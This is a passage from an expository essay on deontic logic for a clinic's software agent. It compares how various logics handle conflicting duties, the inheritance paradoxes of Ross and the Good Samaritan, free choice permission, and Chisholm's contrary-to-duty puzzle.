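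To stop the derivation, a logic has to reject aggregation (line 3), inheritance (line 5) or the principle that a contradiction implies everything (line 4). Each is also useful. Suppose the clinic's agent must tell a patient about a changed appointment by letter or by phone, and the clinic's rules oblige it to respect her request never to be phoned. With m for "the agent mails a letter" and p for "the agent phones", the duties are O(m ∨ p) and O¬p. They don't conflict, and anyone would conclude Om, that the agent must mail a letter. SDL derives Om by aggregating the two duties into O((m ∨ p) ∧ ¬p), whose content logically implies m, and then applying inheritance.

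### Dropping or restricting aggregation

Peter Schotch and Raymond Jennings proposed giving up aggregation in 1981. Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic and Goble's logic P also lack it. All three logics keep inheritance, so line 5 of the derivation stands. But line 3 fails, so the agent never acquires the impossible duty to disclose and not disclose.

One can picture such a logic as having several standards of acceptability, with OA true when at least one standard requires A. Under the clinic's confidentiality policy, no acceptable world contains disclosure, while under the health authority's rules, every acceptable world does. Each standard is consistent on its own. Neither requires the agent to delete the backups, so Ok is false.

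The same picture shows why the duty to send the patient's letter can't be derived. Suppose one standard accepts only worlds where the agent phones and doesn't write, and another accepts only worlds where it does neither. The first makes O(m ∨ p) true and the second makes O¬p true, but no standard requires a letter. So Om doesn't follow from these two duties, even though nobody at the clinic thinks they come from rival standards.

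How much this matters depends on what the logic is used for. A monitor that compares the agent's conduct with each listed duty would still catch an agent that contacted nobody, because that breaches O(m ∨ p). The problem is more serious for an agent that plans its work from derived duties, because it could never prove that it has to write.

A natural compromise is to aggregate duties only when their contents are consistent with each other. Bas van Fraassen called this consistent aggregation. It blocks line 3, because d ∧ ¬d is inconsistent, and it permits the inference about the letter, because (m ∨ p) ∧ ¬p is consistent. Unfortunately the explosion comes back by another route:

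1. Od and O¬d (the conflict)
2. O(d ∨ k) (from Od, by inheritance)
3. O((d ∨ k) ∧ ¬d) (by consistent aggregation, since one can delete the backups without disclosing anything)
4. Ok (by inheritance)

This works for any act compatible with not disclosing. For any other act, one can start from O¬d instead and combine the result with Od. Every logically possible act therefore becomes obligatory, which is hardly better than every act being obligatory. Van der Torre and Tan discuss a problem of this kind under the name "van Fraassen's paradox".

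The bad inference has the same form as the good one. In both, the agent must do one of two things, must not do the first, and so must do the second. They differ in where the disjunctive duty comes from. The clinic adopted the rule "letter or phone" itself, and nothing conflicts with it. The duty to "disclose or delete the backups" is inherited from a duty that conflicts with norm 1.

According to Strasser and colleagues, van der Torre and Tan built a system that separates the two derivations by fixing the order of steps. The first phase allows aggregation but not inheritance, and the second allows inheritance but not aggregation. The system therefore allows the letter derivation, which aggregates before using inheritance, and blocks the bad derivation, which uses inheritance before aggregating. The drawback is that it requires two different O operators and a fixed order of reasoning, which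 van der Torre and Tan admit is strange.

### Letting contradictions stand

A logic that rejects line 4, so that a contradiction no longer implies everything, is called paraconsistent. Such a logic must also reject a step in the usual argument for line 4. Given d ∧ ¬d, d is true, so d ∨ k is true. Since ¬d is also true, k follows. Most paraconsistent logics reject this last step, which is called disjunctive syllogism (from "A or B" and "not A", infer B).

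That step also leads from "letter or phone" and "no phone" to "letter". Wright reports that most of these logics fail on a well-known case of the same form, in which a man ought to fight in a war or perform alternative service, but ought not to fight. Wright adds that such failures aren't conclusive and that people are still working on them.

Peterson takes a related approach with what he calls monoidal logics. His system even keeps axiom D, so a conflict of duties yields a contradiction, but the contradiction doesn't let one derive everything. He also gives up the rule that lets one drop part of a combined premise, so that further circumstances can block a conditional duty. From a duty to do B in circumstances A, and the fact that A and C both hold, one can derive "C together with OB", but one can't then drop C to get OB alone. Peterson welcomes this because C might be an exception to the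 duty. It seems a serious drawback, though, because C might equally be an irrelevant fact, such as that today is Tuesday, and a working agent always knows many such facts.

### Goble's permitted inheritance

Goble's *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) tests several proposals for a conflict-tolerant logic against three criteria of adequacy, finds them all unsatisfactory and offers a new logic. Goble also developed a family of logics, called DPM, that restrict inheritance, so that a duty passes to its logical consequences only if the act is also permitted, meaning that no duty opposes it. Their central rule is that if A logically implies B, then PA → (OA → OB).

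In DPM.1, the simplest of these logics, aggregation holds without restriction, so line 3 stands. Line 5 fails because the agent isn't permitted to both disclose and not disclose. This follows from necessitation, which DPM.1 keeps and which makes the tautology ¬(d ∧ ¬d) obligatory. The indirect derivation through "disclose or delete the backups" also fails, because it starts by drawing a consequence from Od, and O¬d means that disclosure is not permitted.

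DPM.1 still leaves the agent with the duty O(d ∧ ¬d), which nobody could fulfil. Goble's DPM.2 removes it by aggregating two duties only if doing both is permitted. Strasser and colleagues prefer a variant that requires each duty to be permitted separately. The two logics differ on the duty to keep the log, Ol. If the clinic adds a permission to disclose and log together, DPM.2 derives a duty to do both after a request. The variant does not, because norm 1 still forbids disclosure. None of the three logics suffers from the full explosion or the milder ones.

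But the duty to write the letter, Om, no longer follows from the list alone. In DPM.1 the agent can aggregate its duties into O(m ∧ ¬p), a duty to write without phoning. To derive Om from that, it also needs the permission P(m ∧ ¬p), which doesn't follow from the list, so the engineer has to add it by hand. The same permission is enough in DPM.2, while the variant also requires permissions for the two original duties.

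Strasser and colleagues object that this leaves the hard part to the user, who must work out which permissions are safe to add without help from the logic. An engineer who doesn't notice that norms 1 and 4 can conflict might add Pd so that the duty to disclose will have its normal consequences. But Pd is ¬O¬d, which contradicts norm 1, so every formula follows again. In a long rule book, such conflicts may appear only after several steps of inference from the written rules.

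Their own proposal, an adaptive logic, treats every duty as unopposed until the premises show otherwise. It starts from a weak logic such as DPM.1, whose conclusions always stand, and adds a list of abnormalities, which here are conflicts between duties. It interprets the premises as containing as few conflicts as possible. If there are none, the conclusions are exactly those of SDL, and the agent can derive Om without any added permission. When a request creates a conflict about disclosure, the agent withdraws any conclusions that depended on the opposed duties. New premises can therefore remove old conclusions, so the logic is no longer monotonic.

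Their way of minimizing conflicts takes more computation than the main alternative, but it lets one infer from two incompatible duties that the agent must fulfil at least one of them, much as Brink holds. For example, if the agent has a duty to phone each of two patients at nine but has only one line, it must still phone one of them. The inference is useless when one duty is to disclose something and the other is not to disclose it, because any agent will do one or the other anyway.

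| Change to SDL | Line of the derivation that fails | Can the agent derive that it must write? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop D only | None | Yes, but after a conflict it can derive every other duty too |
| Drop D and aggregation | 3 | No |
| Drop D, aggregate only consistent duties | 3 | Yes, but a conflict still makes every possible act obligatory |
| Reject "a contradiction implies everything" | 4 | Not in most such logics |
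| DPM.1 (inheritance only from permitted acts) | 5 | Only with an added permission |
| DPM.2 (aggregation restricted as well) | 3 | Only with an added permission |
| Adaptive version of DPM.1 | 5 | Yes, if nothing opposes the two duties |

All these repairs keep some form of inheritance. Other logicians would reject inheritance altogether, for reasons that have little to do with conflicts.

### A weak logic from the Mīmāṃsā school

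The Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy, active from the last centuries BCE into the twentieth century, worked on conflicts between duties. Its main subject was the interpretation of the commands in the Vedas, which are sacred texts. Mīmāṃsā thinkers assumed that the commands are consistent and formulated general rules of interpretation to explain away apparent contradictions. *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues, 2015) turns some of these rules into axioms.

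Their logic, bMDL, uses the two-place operator O(B/A), "given A, B is obligatory", and a necessity operator □. It has three axioms about obligation.

- Inheritance: if B necessarily involves C, and B is obligatory given A, then C is obligatory given A. The source is the rule that a duty to accomplish something also prescribes whatever its accomplishment presupposes.
- No conflict under one condition: if B and C exclude each other, they are not both obligatory given A. This comes from a rule against using one thing for two incompatible purposes at the same time.
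- Equivalent conditions: if A and C are necessarily equivalent, whatever is obligatory given A is obligatory given C. A discussion of who is eligible to perform sacrifices suggested this one.

Together they imply that a contradiction is never obligatory. There is no axiom of aggregation.

bMDL is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula is a theorem. Ciabattoni and colleagues give the procedure. It works backwards from the formula, looking for simpler statements from which a proof could derive it, and keeps a history of what it has already tried so that it can't go round in circles. If the search fails, the failure itself supplies a finite model in which the formula is false. The worst-case running time is at most exponential, which is acceptable for a short rule book.

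Their test case is the Śyena, a sacrifice that kills the performer's enemy. The Vedas forbid harming any living being, but they also prescribe the Śyena for anyone who desires to harm an enemy. In SDL the two commands contradict each other as soon as someone has that desire, just as norms 1 and 4 do as soon as a request arrives. In bMDL the ban on harm holds under any condition and is written O(¬harm/⊤), where ⊤ is a formula that is always true. The command to sacrifice is written O(Śyena/desire). Because the conditions differ, the no-conflict axiom doesn't apply and the two commands are consistent.

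Ciabattoni and colleagues prove this with a model of eight worlds. In one of them nobody desires or does harm, so nobody breaches either command. They argue that this agrees with Prabhākara, one of the school's chief authors, who held that the Vedas call the Śyena obligatory without impelling anyone to perform it. A modern scholar had dismissed that claim as meaningless. A later author, Veṅkaṭanātha, read the command as telling someone already determined to break the general ban how best to do so. Ciabattoni and colleagues think extensions of the logic could help with machines that have only bad options, such as a self-driving vehicle that cannot avoid harming someone.

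The clinic can use the same formalization, O(¬d/⊤) and O(d/a), which is consistent. Prabhākara's solution is less useful to the clinic's agent. A person can comply with both Vedic commands by not wanting to kill anyone, but the agent can't prevent the authority from sending a request, and once one arrives, every course of action breaches one of the two norms. bMDL avoids contradiction by keeping the two conditions separate, so it doesn't determine which duty applies when both hold. If the clinic had opposed rules for the same condition, such as one requiring and one forbidding disclosure on a lawful request, they would be inconsistent in bMDL, as in SDL. bMDL also lacks aggregation, so it can't derive the duty to write the letter.

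### Wright's case against tolerance

Wright thinks all these attempts to live with conflicts have the wrong aim. Wright's argument starts from Kant's philosophy of law. People who try in good faith to respect each other's rights will still disagree about what those rights are, and no private person has the authority to impose an answer on the others, so a legitimate public authority has to settle the matter through law. Forcing someone to obey two contradictory laws would be arbitrary, so the laws it enforces must be consistent. Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable. Wright reads this as a demand on lawmakers, because it seems false as a description of existing law.

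On this view, a conflict is a sign that the rules need amending. In Wright's example, a minor intentionally kills someone, and one statute requires punishment for such killings while another forbids punishing minors. Suppose punishment always means imprisonment. Under Goble's permitted inheritance, the court both must and must not punish her, but it doesn't follow that the court must imprison her. This avoids absurd conclusions but doesn't help the court reach a verdict. The court could decide the case by exempting minors from the first statute, excluding killings from the second, or ranking the two.

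Wright's alternative keeps the classical principles and gives up monotonicity. When the rules conflict with the facts of a case, the reasoner looks at the largest sets of rules that are consistent with those facts. In the clinic example, there are two such sets after a request, one without norm 1 and one without norm 4. A cautious ("skeptical") reasoner accepts only what follows from both sets. It would conclude nothing about disclosure, but would still conclude that the agent must write to the patient who refuses phone calls, since both sets contain the rules about letters and SDL applies in full within each. Most of the weakened logics give a worse result. Wright wants the "credulous" version, which commits to exactly one of the sets, because a court has to reach a conclusion to do its job.

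The implementation uses answer set programming, in which the programmer writes rules with exceptions and a solver lists every consistent and justified set of conclusions. Wright first tries "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers". The killer here is a minor, so both exceptions apply, neither rule does, and the solver returns only the facts of the case. It works better to give each rule the exception "unless it is qualified" and to label the qualifications. The solver then finds three answers. In the first, the rule about minors is qualified and the minor should be punished. In the second, the rule about killers is qualified and she should not be punished. In the third, both rules are qualified and the program decides nothing. A further line requires a ruling, which eliminates the third answer.

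In a second example, a shooting falls under both the ban on murder and the permission to use force in self-defence. The solver again finds two answers. Because criminal law settled this question long ago, Wright adds self-defence to the murder rule as an exception, which leaves only the answer that permits the shooting.

This does what Wright wants from a logic of law. It makes the conflict visible, gives the exact amendment each way out would require, and keeps the amended rule available for the next case. Each rule that can be qualified doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten such rules give 1,024, though the solver discards the inconsistent ones. The program does not choose among the answers that remain. In the self-defence case, existing law settled the choice. Where there is no such law, if an agent took the first answer its solver printed, the outcome of a legal question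 would depend on the solver's search algorithm.

### An agent that has to act now

Suppose the request arrives at ten on a Friday night. The authority wants the record by midnight, and the compliance officer isn't answering. An agent that runs on one of Goble's logics can conclude that it must disclose the record and must not disclose it, and the conflict won't spread to its other work. An agent that runs on Wright's program can report that one of two norms needs an exception, but neither agent can determine what to do about the record.

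Peterson concludes from such cases that someone outside the logic has to intervene, and that automating this kind of reasoning would require constant interaction between human and machine. This does not help an agent that must act before midnight. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, which makes the same Kantian argument as Wright, considers the case where no law decides. Justice then requires the authorities to settle the matter, and any settlement reached by due process will do. Its example is a self-driving car that must hit either five people who are illegally crossing a highway or a motorcyclist in the next lane. One state's liability rules would lead the manufacturer to spare the five and another's to spare the motorcyclist, and both states may enforce their rules. Until some authority has decided, neither duty can be justly enforced, and one may resolve the conflict however one wishes.

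The clinic shouldn't be satisfied with "however one wishes", because it can never take back a disclosure but can usually send a late record on Monday with an apology. That usually favours holding the file, but if the authority is tracing an outbreak, a two-day delay may lead to deaths. Someone at the clinic has to weigh these risks in advance for each kind of request and give the agent a fallback, such as holding the file and ringing a second officer.

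A conflict-tolerant logic has an advantage here because the conflict has to trigger the fallback. With h for "the agent holds the file and rings the second officer", the rule would be (Od ∧ O¬d) → Oh. In SDL the if-part is a contradiction, so the rule is a trivial theorem and adds nothing to the list. In Goble's logics the if-part can be true, and the rule then yields Oh. The clinic also has to tell the software to act on Oh ahead of the two opposed duties, which is already a simple priority.

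But a fallback that fires every week is good evidence for Wright's view that the clinic has been tolerating a mistake in its rules. The engineer could easily have found this mistake before release by adding the condition a to the list and rerunning the consistency test. She could do the same for the condition of every other conditional norm, alone and in pairs, which takes 465 tests for thirty such norms. The tests will miss some conflicts that depend on three conditions at once, or on a stop sign that nobody has put up yet, and the agent needs its fallback for those. For the health authority's requests, it needs only a better norm 1. If the clinic forbids disclosure except on a lawful request, the norm becomes ¬a → O¬d, and SDL can handle it together with norm 4 when a request arrives.

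## Whether a duty extends to its logical consequences

Inheritance is the principle that a duty extends to whatever its content logically implies. Some critics object to it even where duties don't conflict, because it turns one sensible duty into any number of strange ones. An engineer can keep, restrict or switch off inheritance, but she needs to know what the strange duties could make an agent do and what else she would lose by removing them.

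### Notify the patient or erase her record

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross gave the best-known example in 1941. If someone ought to mail a letter, then by inheritance he ought to mail it or burn it. Similarly, if the clinic's agent must notify the patient after a leak, then it ought to notify her or erase her record. Let e stand for "the agent erases her record".

1. On (the duty to notify)
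2. n → (n ∨ e) (a tautology)
3. On → O(n ∨ e) (from line 2, by inheritance)
4. O(n ∨ e) (from lines 1 and 3, by modus ponens)

The agent could apparently fulfil this last duty by erasing the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the offender in Ross's example pleading that he did at least one thing right by burning the letter. Its older edition adds that someone who doesn't mail the letter would seem to breach the new duty by not burning it. Goble's restriction on inheritance doesn't help, because it blocks the inference only when some duty opposes the original act, and no duty opposes notifying the patient.

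Badly designed software might erase a medical record because of this argument, though no sensible person would. Suppose an agent works through its duties one at a time, and the patient has moved without leaving an address. The agent marks On as impossible, goes on to O(n ∨ e), and erases the record because that is the only way left to fulfil the second duty. A compliance checker could make a related mistake if it scored agents by the share of duties they fulfil, since an agent that erased the record would fulfil one of the two duties and outscore an agent that left it alone and fulfilled neither.

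The usual defence of inheritance is that O(n ∨ e) means only that every acceptable world contains notice or erasure, which is true because every acceptable world contains notice. An agent that erases the record and notifies nobody still violates On. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen blamed the paradox on an elementary confusion. Hector-Neri Castañeda pointed out that nobody who knew that John ought to mail the letter would say only that he ought to mail it or burn it. On his view, the sentence sounds wrong because it is an odd thing to say, not because it is false.

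This defence seems right about the logic, and it also shows that derived duties cannot cause errors in a checker that tests every norm on the clinic's list and reports each breach. An agent that satisfies the whole list also satisfies everything the list implies, and the checker reports any agent that breaches On, whatever else the agent has done.

The checker is no longer safe if it gives credit for fulfilling derived duties. Inheritance also yields O(n ∨ ¬e) from On, so an agent that erases the record without notifying the patient fulfils O(n ∨ e) but breaches O(n ∨ ¬e). The same holds for any other act, so the score would depend on which duties the program derived. Problems can also arise when one program passes a derived duty to another without the original. A records program that received only the instruction "notify or erase" would have no basis for choosing notification over erasure.

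*Logical tools for handling change in agent-based systems* (2008) helps explain what is odd about Ross's duty. From two independent duties, to post a letter and to water the plants, inheritance yields a duty to post the letter or not water the plants, which the book calls obvious nonsense. Yet after an accident, a duty to call an ambulance or give first aid is reasonable. The problem therefore comes from adding an option that breaches another duty, not from the word "or" itself. At the clinic, a program could discard any derived duty that contains such an option, but it would discard "notify or erase" only if someone had specified that the agent must not erase records.

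Two papers on answer set programming, the rule-based method that Wright used for conflicting laws, avoid Ross's duty in different ways. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) denies that there is a paradox, because a programmer has no basis for a rule that connects mailing a letter with burning it. That is right about factual rules, but Ross's argument doesn't need one. "Notify or erase" follows from "notify" by the meaning of "or", so inheritance turns a duty to notify into a duty to notify or erase without any added rule. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) changes the encoding so that Ross's duty doesn't follow. It represents a duty to do one of two things as two separate answers from the solver, each containing one way to fulfil the duty. This amounts to restricting inheritance, and the 2025 paper seems to do the same.

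### The Good Samaritan

Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox (1958) uses inheritance to drop part of a duty's content, whereas Ross used it to add an alternative. Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Doing so means both that Jones helps Smith and that Smith has been robbed. If the duty covers both, then by inheritance it ought to be the case that Smith has been robbed.

An engineer could easily make this mistake with the clinic's norm 2 by paraphrasing it as "the agent must notify the patient whose record it has disclosed" and writing O(d ∧ n). Inheritance then yields Od, a duty to disclose a record, which contradicts norm 1.

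Switching off inheritance removes Od but leaves O(d ∧ n), which the agent can fulfil only by leaking a record. The checker that was safe against Ross's paradox would now report a breach every day the agent kept all its records confidential. The formula is at fault because it makes the disclosure part of the duty, when the disclosure is only the circumstance in which the agent must notify someone. The clinic's case therefore supports Castañeda and James Tomberlin, who argued that the Good Samaritan paradox is really about conditional obligation.

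### What goes missing without inheritance

Suppose the engineer switches inheritance off anyway and uses the logic E with axiom D. Let v stand for "the agent discloses Ms. Vega's record". Since "a record" covers every patient's record, d is short for a long disjunction that includes v, and ¬d logically implies ¬v. The ban on disclosing any record therefore yields O¬v in SDL, but not in E with axiom D.

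Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, report a dispute between Goble and John Broome about whether a duty extends to its logical consequences. Goble imagines a law against camping on public streets at any time. A camper who pleads that the law doesn't mention Thursday night has a weak defence. Broome replies that the camper broke the law against camping at any time, so convicting him doesn't require a law about Thursdays.

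Broome's reply works for a monitor that tests the facts against the list. When the agent discloses Ms. Vega's record, v is true, so d follows by ordinary logic, and norm 1 forbids d. The monitor would miss the breach only if it looked for a duty that mentions Ms. Vega. An agent can use the same method before acting by working out what would be true if it sent the file.

Conflicts between norms are harder to find in E with D. Suppose the clinic adds a rule that the agent must send Ms. Vega's record to her surgeon, which entails Ov. In SDL, O¬v follows from norm 1 and contradicts Ov. In E with D, the two norms are consistent, because D only rules out a duty to do something together with a duty not to do the same thing. The engineer's consistency check would miss the conflict, and the clinic would learn of it when the surgeon asked for the record.

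Governatori and Mullins side with Broome, at least for law. They extend Goble's example with a second norm permitting camping on Tuesdays. Full inheritance would derive a ban on Tuesday camping from the general ban, contradicting the permission. They think the safest conclusion is that there is no Tuesday ban. But they want to keep some inferences of this kind, so they suggest that legal systems probably contain a defeasible rule of closure: if X is obligatory and X implies Y, conclude that Y is obligatory unless an opposing norm prevails. The permission defeats the inference for Tuesdays but not for Thursdays.

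The clinic could use this rule for patients who have signed a release. If Ms. Vega has signed one, the agent may disclose her record, and the ban extends to everyone else's. But the general ban still forbids disclosing any record, so a monitor that tests norm 1 against the facts would report a breach when the agent disclosed hers, unless the monitor also treated the permission as an exception.

A second example concerns fires in a forest. Campers must not light a fire of any sort, and park rangers must light their fire with a gas burner. Without inheritance, the two norms don't formally conflict even for a ranger who is camping. The defeasible rule reveals the conflict by deriving, from the ban on fires, a duty not to light the gas burner. Whichever of the original norms has priority then wins. (This depends on reading the second norm as a duty to light a fire. If it only says that any fire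 must be a gas fire, the ranger can comply with both norms by staying cold.)

Governatori and Mullins think that two duties should both remain binding even when their consequences conflict. They cite *J Lauritzen A.S. v Wijsmuller B.V.*, in which a company planned to use two ships, Super Servant 1 and Super Servant 2, for two contracts. Super Servant 2 sank, and the company could not perform both contracts with the remaining ship. With full inheritance, one contract yields a duty to use Super Servant 1 and the other a duty not to use it, so the contracts contradict each other in SDL. The court held the company in breach of the contract it had abandoned and ordered it to pay damages, which makes sense only if both duties were still binding.

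### Using inheritance to find conflicts

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) keeps inheritance, the principle that a duty extends to its logical consequences, because it shows where norms conflict. The paper then resolves the conflicts with default rules, which allow a conclusion unless something blocks it. Its agent has to handle a person changing her mind, as when a sister says "Do not help me cook" and some weeks later says "Help me cook these vegetables."

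Their calculus separates what a person has said from what the agent infers she believes. Each statement has a time and a context, and marks one act as obligatory, optional or impermissible. A duty to do something implies a duty to do any more general act, so a duty to wear a helmet on a bike implies a duty to wear head protection on a bike. A ban also covers more specific acts, so a ban on cooking covers cooking vegetables. When an act is optional, more general acts are not impermissible and more specific ones are not obligatory. All these inferences also apply in more specific contexts, such as riding the bike at night. If a later statement contradicts an earlier one along such a chain of inferences, it blocks the earlier inference.

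Olson and colleagues prove a dozen theorems about how this works. If the sister forbids cooking vegetables and later says that the agent must help cook them, helping becomes obligatory while cooking peppers remains forbidden. If she says these in the opposite order, the ban completely cancels the duty to help. If she says that the agent must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables in the morning, the two statements don't conflict, because the agent can cook something else. Many systems handle this last case by preferring the more specific norm. Olson and colleagues call that strategy a "red herring", because with inheritance there is no conflict to resolve.

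That conclusion makes more sense for a sister than for a clinic. Suppose the clinic tells the agent in March to send Ms. Vega's record to her surgeon, and a new handbook in June repeats that the agent must not disclose any record. Under the calculus, the handbook would cancel the March instruction. Lawyers often presume instead that a later general rule leaves an earlier special one in force. Olson and colleagues say that they are modelling one agent's changing beliefs, and that work closer to legal theory treats norms as an unordered set. They leave norms from several people or institutions to future work. They prove their results, but were still implementing the calculus when they wrote.

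The calculus avoids Ross's paradox because its norms can only apply to single named acts. It can't express a duty to notify or erase, so it can't derive one. But it can't express the clinic's rule "letter or phone" either. One could add a named act, "contact the patient", that both sending a letter and phoning imply. But duties don't carry over to more specific acts, so the agent could not conclude from a duty to contact the patient and a ban on phoning her that it must send a letter.

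### "You may send a letter or a text"

SDL derives an unwanted "or" from duties, and it also fails to derive the conclusions people expect from permissions. If the clinic tells the agent that it may send reminders by letter or by text message, anyone would take this to mean that it may send a letter and that it may send a text. Von Wright noticed this pattern in "you may work or relax", and logicians call it free choice permission. SDL doesn't support the inference because P(A ∨ B) is true when some acceptable world contains A or B, and that world might contain only letters.

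One could add the missing principle, P(A ∨ B) → (PA ∧ PB), as an axiom. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) describes the consequences.

1. A → (A ∨ B) (a tautology)
2. PA → P(A ∨ B) (from line 1, by inheritance for permissions)
3. PA → (PA ∧ PB) (from line 2, by free choice)
4. PA → PB (from line 3)

Since B can be anything, permission to send a reminder becomes permission to delete the backups. If everything is permitted, nothing is obligatory, and the clinic's list of duties becomes inconsistent. Governatori and Rotolo stress that any logic with inheritance for permissions has this problem, not just SDL, so a designer who wants free choice must give up either inheritance or classical "or". Governatori and Rotolo give up inheritance and keep the rule that equivalent formulas have the same status.

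They also think that free choice needs a restriction. At dinner, etiquette allows guests to eat or to talk, but forbids talking while eating, so someone who is eating should not be able to conclude that talking is permitted. The natural restriction is to derive a permission for each option only if nothing forbids that option. In SDL this doesn't help, because PA already means that nothing forbids A, so the restricted principle assumes what it concludes. The restriction needs a second kind of permission to have any effect.

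### When the rules are silent

An act is weakly permitted when there is no duty against it, and strongly permitted when a norm expressly permits it. SDL's P expresses weak permission. Governatori and Rotolo's language includes both kinds, so they can state the guarded principle in two parts. When an agent has express permission to do A or B, it has express permission to do B if A is forbidden, and to do each if neither is forbidden.

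Suppose the clinic expressly permits reminders by letter, phone or text, and a patient has refused calls. The first part removes phone calls and leaves express permission for "letter or text". The second part then gives the agent express permission for each, provided nothing else forbids either. It doesn't give permission to send both.

Express permission can't satisfy both inheritance and the guarded principle. If an agent had express permission to send reminders, inheritance would give it express permission to send reminders or reorganize the archive. If neither act were forbidden, the guarded principle would then give it express permission to reorganize the archive, though no norm had mentioned it. Every weak permission would become a strong one, and the distinction would be lost.

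The distinction between strong and weak permission matters because other norms can depend on it. Governatori and Mullins give an example with three sections of a tax law. The first requires anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year to pay tax there on worldwide income. The second exempts citizens of countries with a tax treaty if they keep their fiscal residence at home. Under the third, a person who is exempt for any other reason and chooses not to pay must declare where she does pay. Someone exempt under the second section has a strong permission not to pay. Someone who spent only a month in Italy has a weak one, so only she has to make the declaration.

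The clinic could use a rule of the same form, requiring the agent to ask the compliance officer before doing anything about patients that is only weakly permitted. Governatori and Mullins treat an act as weakly permitted whenever no ban on it can be derived. The list doesn't mention telling a patient of the health authority's request, so that act would be weakly permitted, though in SDL no permission follows from the omission. The agent could send reminders without asking, because those are expressly permitted. This is less restrictive than making the agent ask about everything, and safer than letting it do whatever no rule forbids.

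Conflicting norms can make a permission unclear too. Suppose one norm requires an act, another forbids it, nothing ranks them, and a third norm applies whenever the act is permitted. A skeptical reasoner accepts neither duty. Governatori and Mullins argue that it should then count both the act and its omission as permitted, because a judge has to decide whether the third norm applies. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, reject skepticism about norms altogether, arguing that it excludes viable obligations too early. A more practical objection is that if an agent does whatever it can prove permissible, Governatori and Mullins's solution would let it release a file just because its rules about releasing it conflict. The agent should treat a permission that comes only from an unresolved conflict as a reason to ask someone.

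### Choosing a setting

The right setting depends on what someone will do with the derived duty or permission, and a single agent may need several settings.

The engineer should keep full inheritance when checking a rule book before release, because a missed collision can lead to a leak, whereas "notify or erase" on a printout only wastes a reader's time. If an expected exception such as Ms. Vega's release makes the list inconsistent, the engineer can write the exception into the general norm.

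If an agent plans from derived duties, its designer should restrict inheritance. A ban can extend to more specific acts unless a norm on the agent's list permits or requires one of them. The agent shouldn't derive a duty to do A or B from a duty to do A. It should also store each derived duty with the norm it came from, so that it never treats the derived duty as fulfilled while the original norm is breached.

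A designer should drop inheritance, the rule that a duty extends to its logical consequences, for express permissions, and a checker should give an agent no credit for fulfilling derived duties. If her software has only one setting for duties, she should probably leave inheritance on and have the checker test the agent against only the listed duties. She can then ignore Ross's paradox, but she still has to make sure that no formula requires the agent to both disclose a record and notify the patient, because inheritance would derive a duty to disclose from it.

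## Duties that arise after a violation

Norm 2, the duty to notify a patient whose record the agent has disclosed, applies only when the agent has broken norm 1. It therefore has to be a conditional, which SDL has no good way to write. Suppose the agent has just emailed a record to the wrong address. A new employee who had read norms 1 to 3 would know that the email should not have gone out and that, since it has, someone must tell the patient.

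Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963. A man ought to go to the help of his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others, so a formalization should keep them consistent and logically independent. At the clinic, norm 1 corresponds to the duty to go, norm 3 to the duty to tell them, and norm 2 to the duty not to tell them.

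### Four formalizations in SDL

O can apply to a whole conditional or only to its then-part, so an engineer can write the two conditional norms in four ways. Each list below also contains norm 1, O¬d, and the fact d. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the first three lists.

| Norm 2 | Norm 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| d → On | O(¬d → ¬n) | The list is inconsistent |
| O(d → n) | O(¬d → ¬n) | Norm 2 follows from norm 1 |
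| d → On | ¬d → O¬n | Norm 3 follows from the fact d |
| O(d → n) | ¬d → O¬n | Norm 2 follows from norm 1, and norm 3 from d |

The first row is closest to Chisholm's wording. O¬d and O(¬d → ¬n) give O¬n by axiom K, while d and d → On give On. Axiom D rules out having both O¬n and On.

In the second row, ¬d logically implies d → n, so norm 2 follows from norm 1 by inheritance. But O(d → k) follows in the same way, where k means that the agent deletes the backups, so the formula doesn't link leaks to notices in particular. Worse, after a leak O¬n follows instead of On, so an agent that had leaked the record and acted on its derived duties would not send a notice.

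Even if an engineer accepts the redundancy because the third row yields On, O¬d and On combine by aggregation into O(¬d ∧ n), a duty to keep the record confidential and notify the patient of its disclosure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses this result, usually called the pragmatic oddity. At the clinic it is a duty to send a false alarm, which norm 3 is meant to prevent.

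In the *Journal of Applied Logics* (2017), Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a fairly simple fix for the redundancy. It adds an operator □, "necessarily", and uses □(d → On) and □(¬d → O¬n), so that each conditional has to hold in every world and not just the actual one. The list is then consistent and no norm follows from the rest, but the false alarm is still obligatory. The fix also fails if the clinic merges norms 1 and 3 into a single duty neither to disclose nor to notify, because O(¬d ∧ ¬n) contradicts On as soon as a record leaks.

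### What weakening the logic achieves

Dropping only axiom D leaves the agent with both On and O¬n, and the explosion follows. Dropping aggregation works better than one might expect, because K depends on aggregation, and without it O¬n no longer follows from norms 1 and 3 in the first row. The list is then consistent, On still follows, and nothing combines the ban on disclosure with the duty to notify. However, the agent can no longer derive that it must write to the patient who refuses phone calls.

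But the weaker logic still can't express what is best after a leak. Suppose two clinics both forbid leaking records and notifying patients of leaks that didn't happen. After a leak, one clinic wants the patient notified and the other wants silence. If each accepts only the world with no leak and no notice, the same SDL formulas are true for both. SDL can't represent their disagreement about which of two unacceptable worlds is worse, because its models sort worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable.

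A neighbourhood model could include "notify" among the duties at worlds where a record has been disclosed. But it would then be one more ordinary duty alongside the ban, with nothing to mark it as the best the agent can still do. Removing more axioms won't fix this, because the logic's vocabulary can't express that distinction.

### Ranking the outcomes

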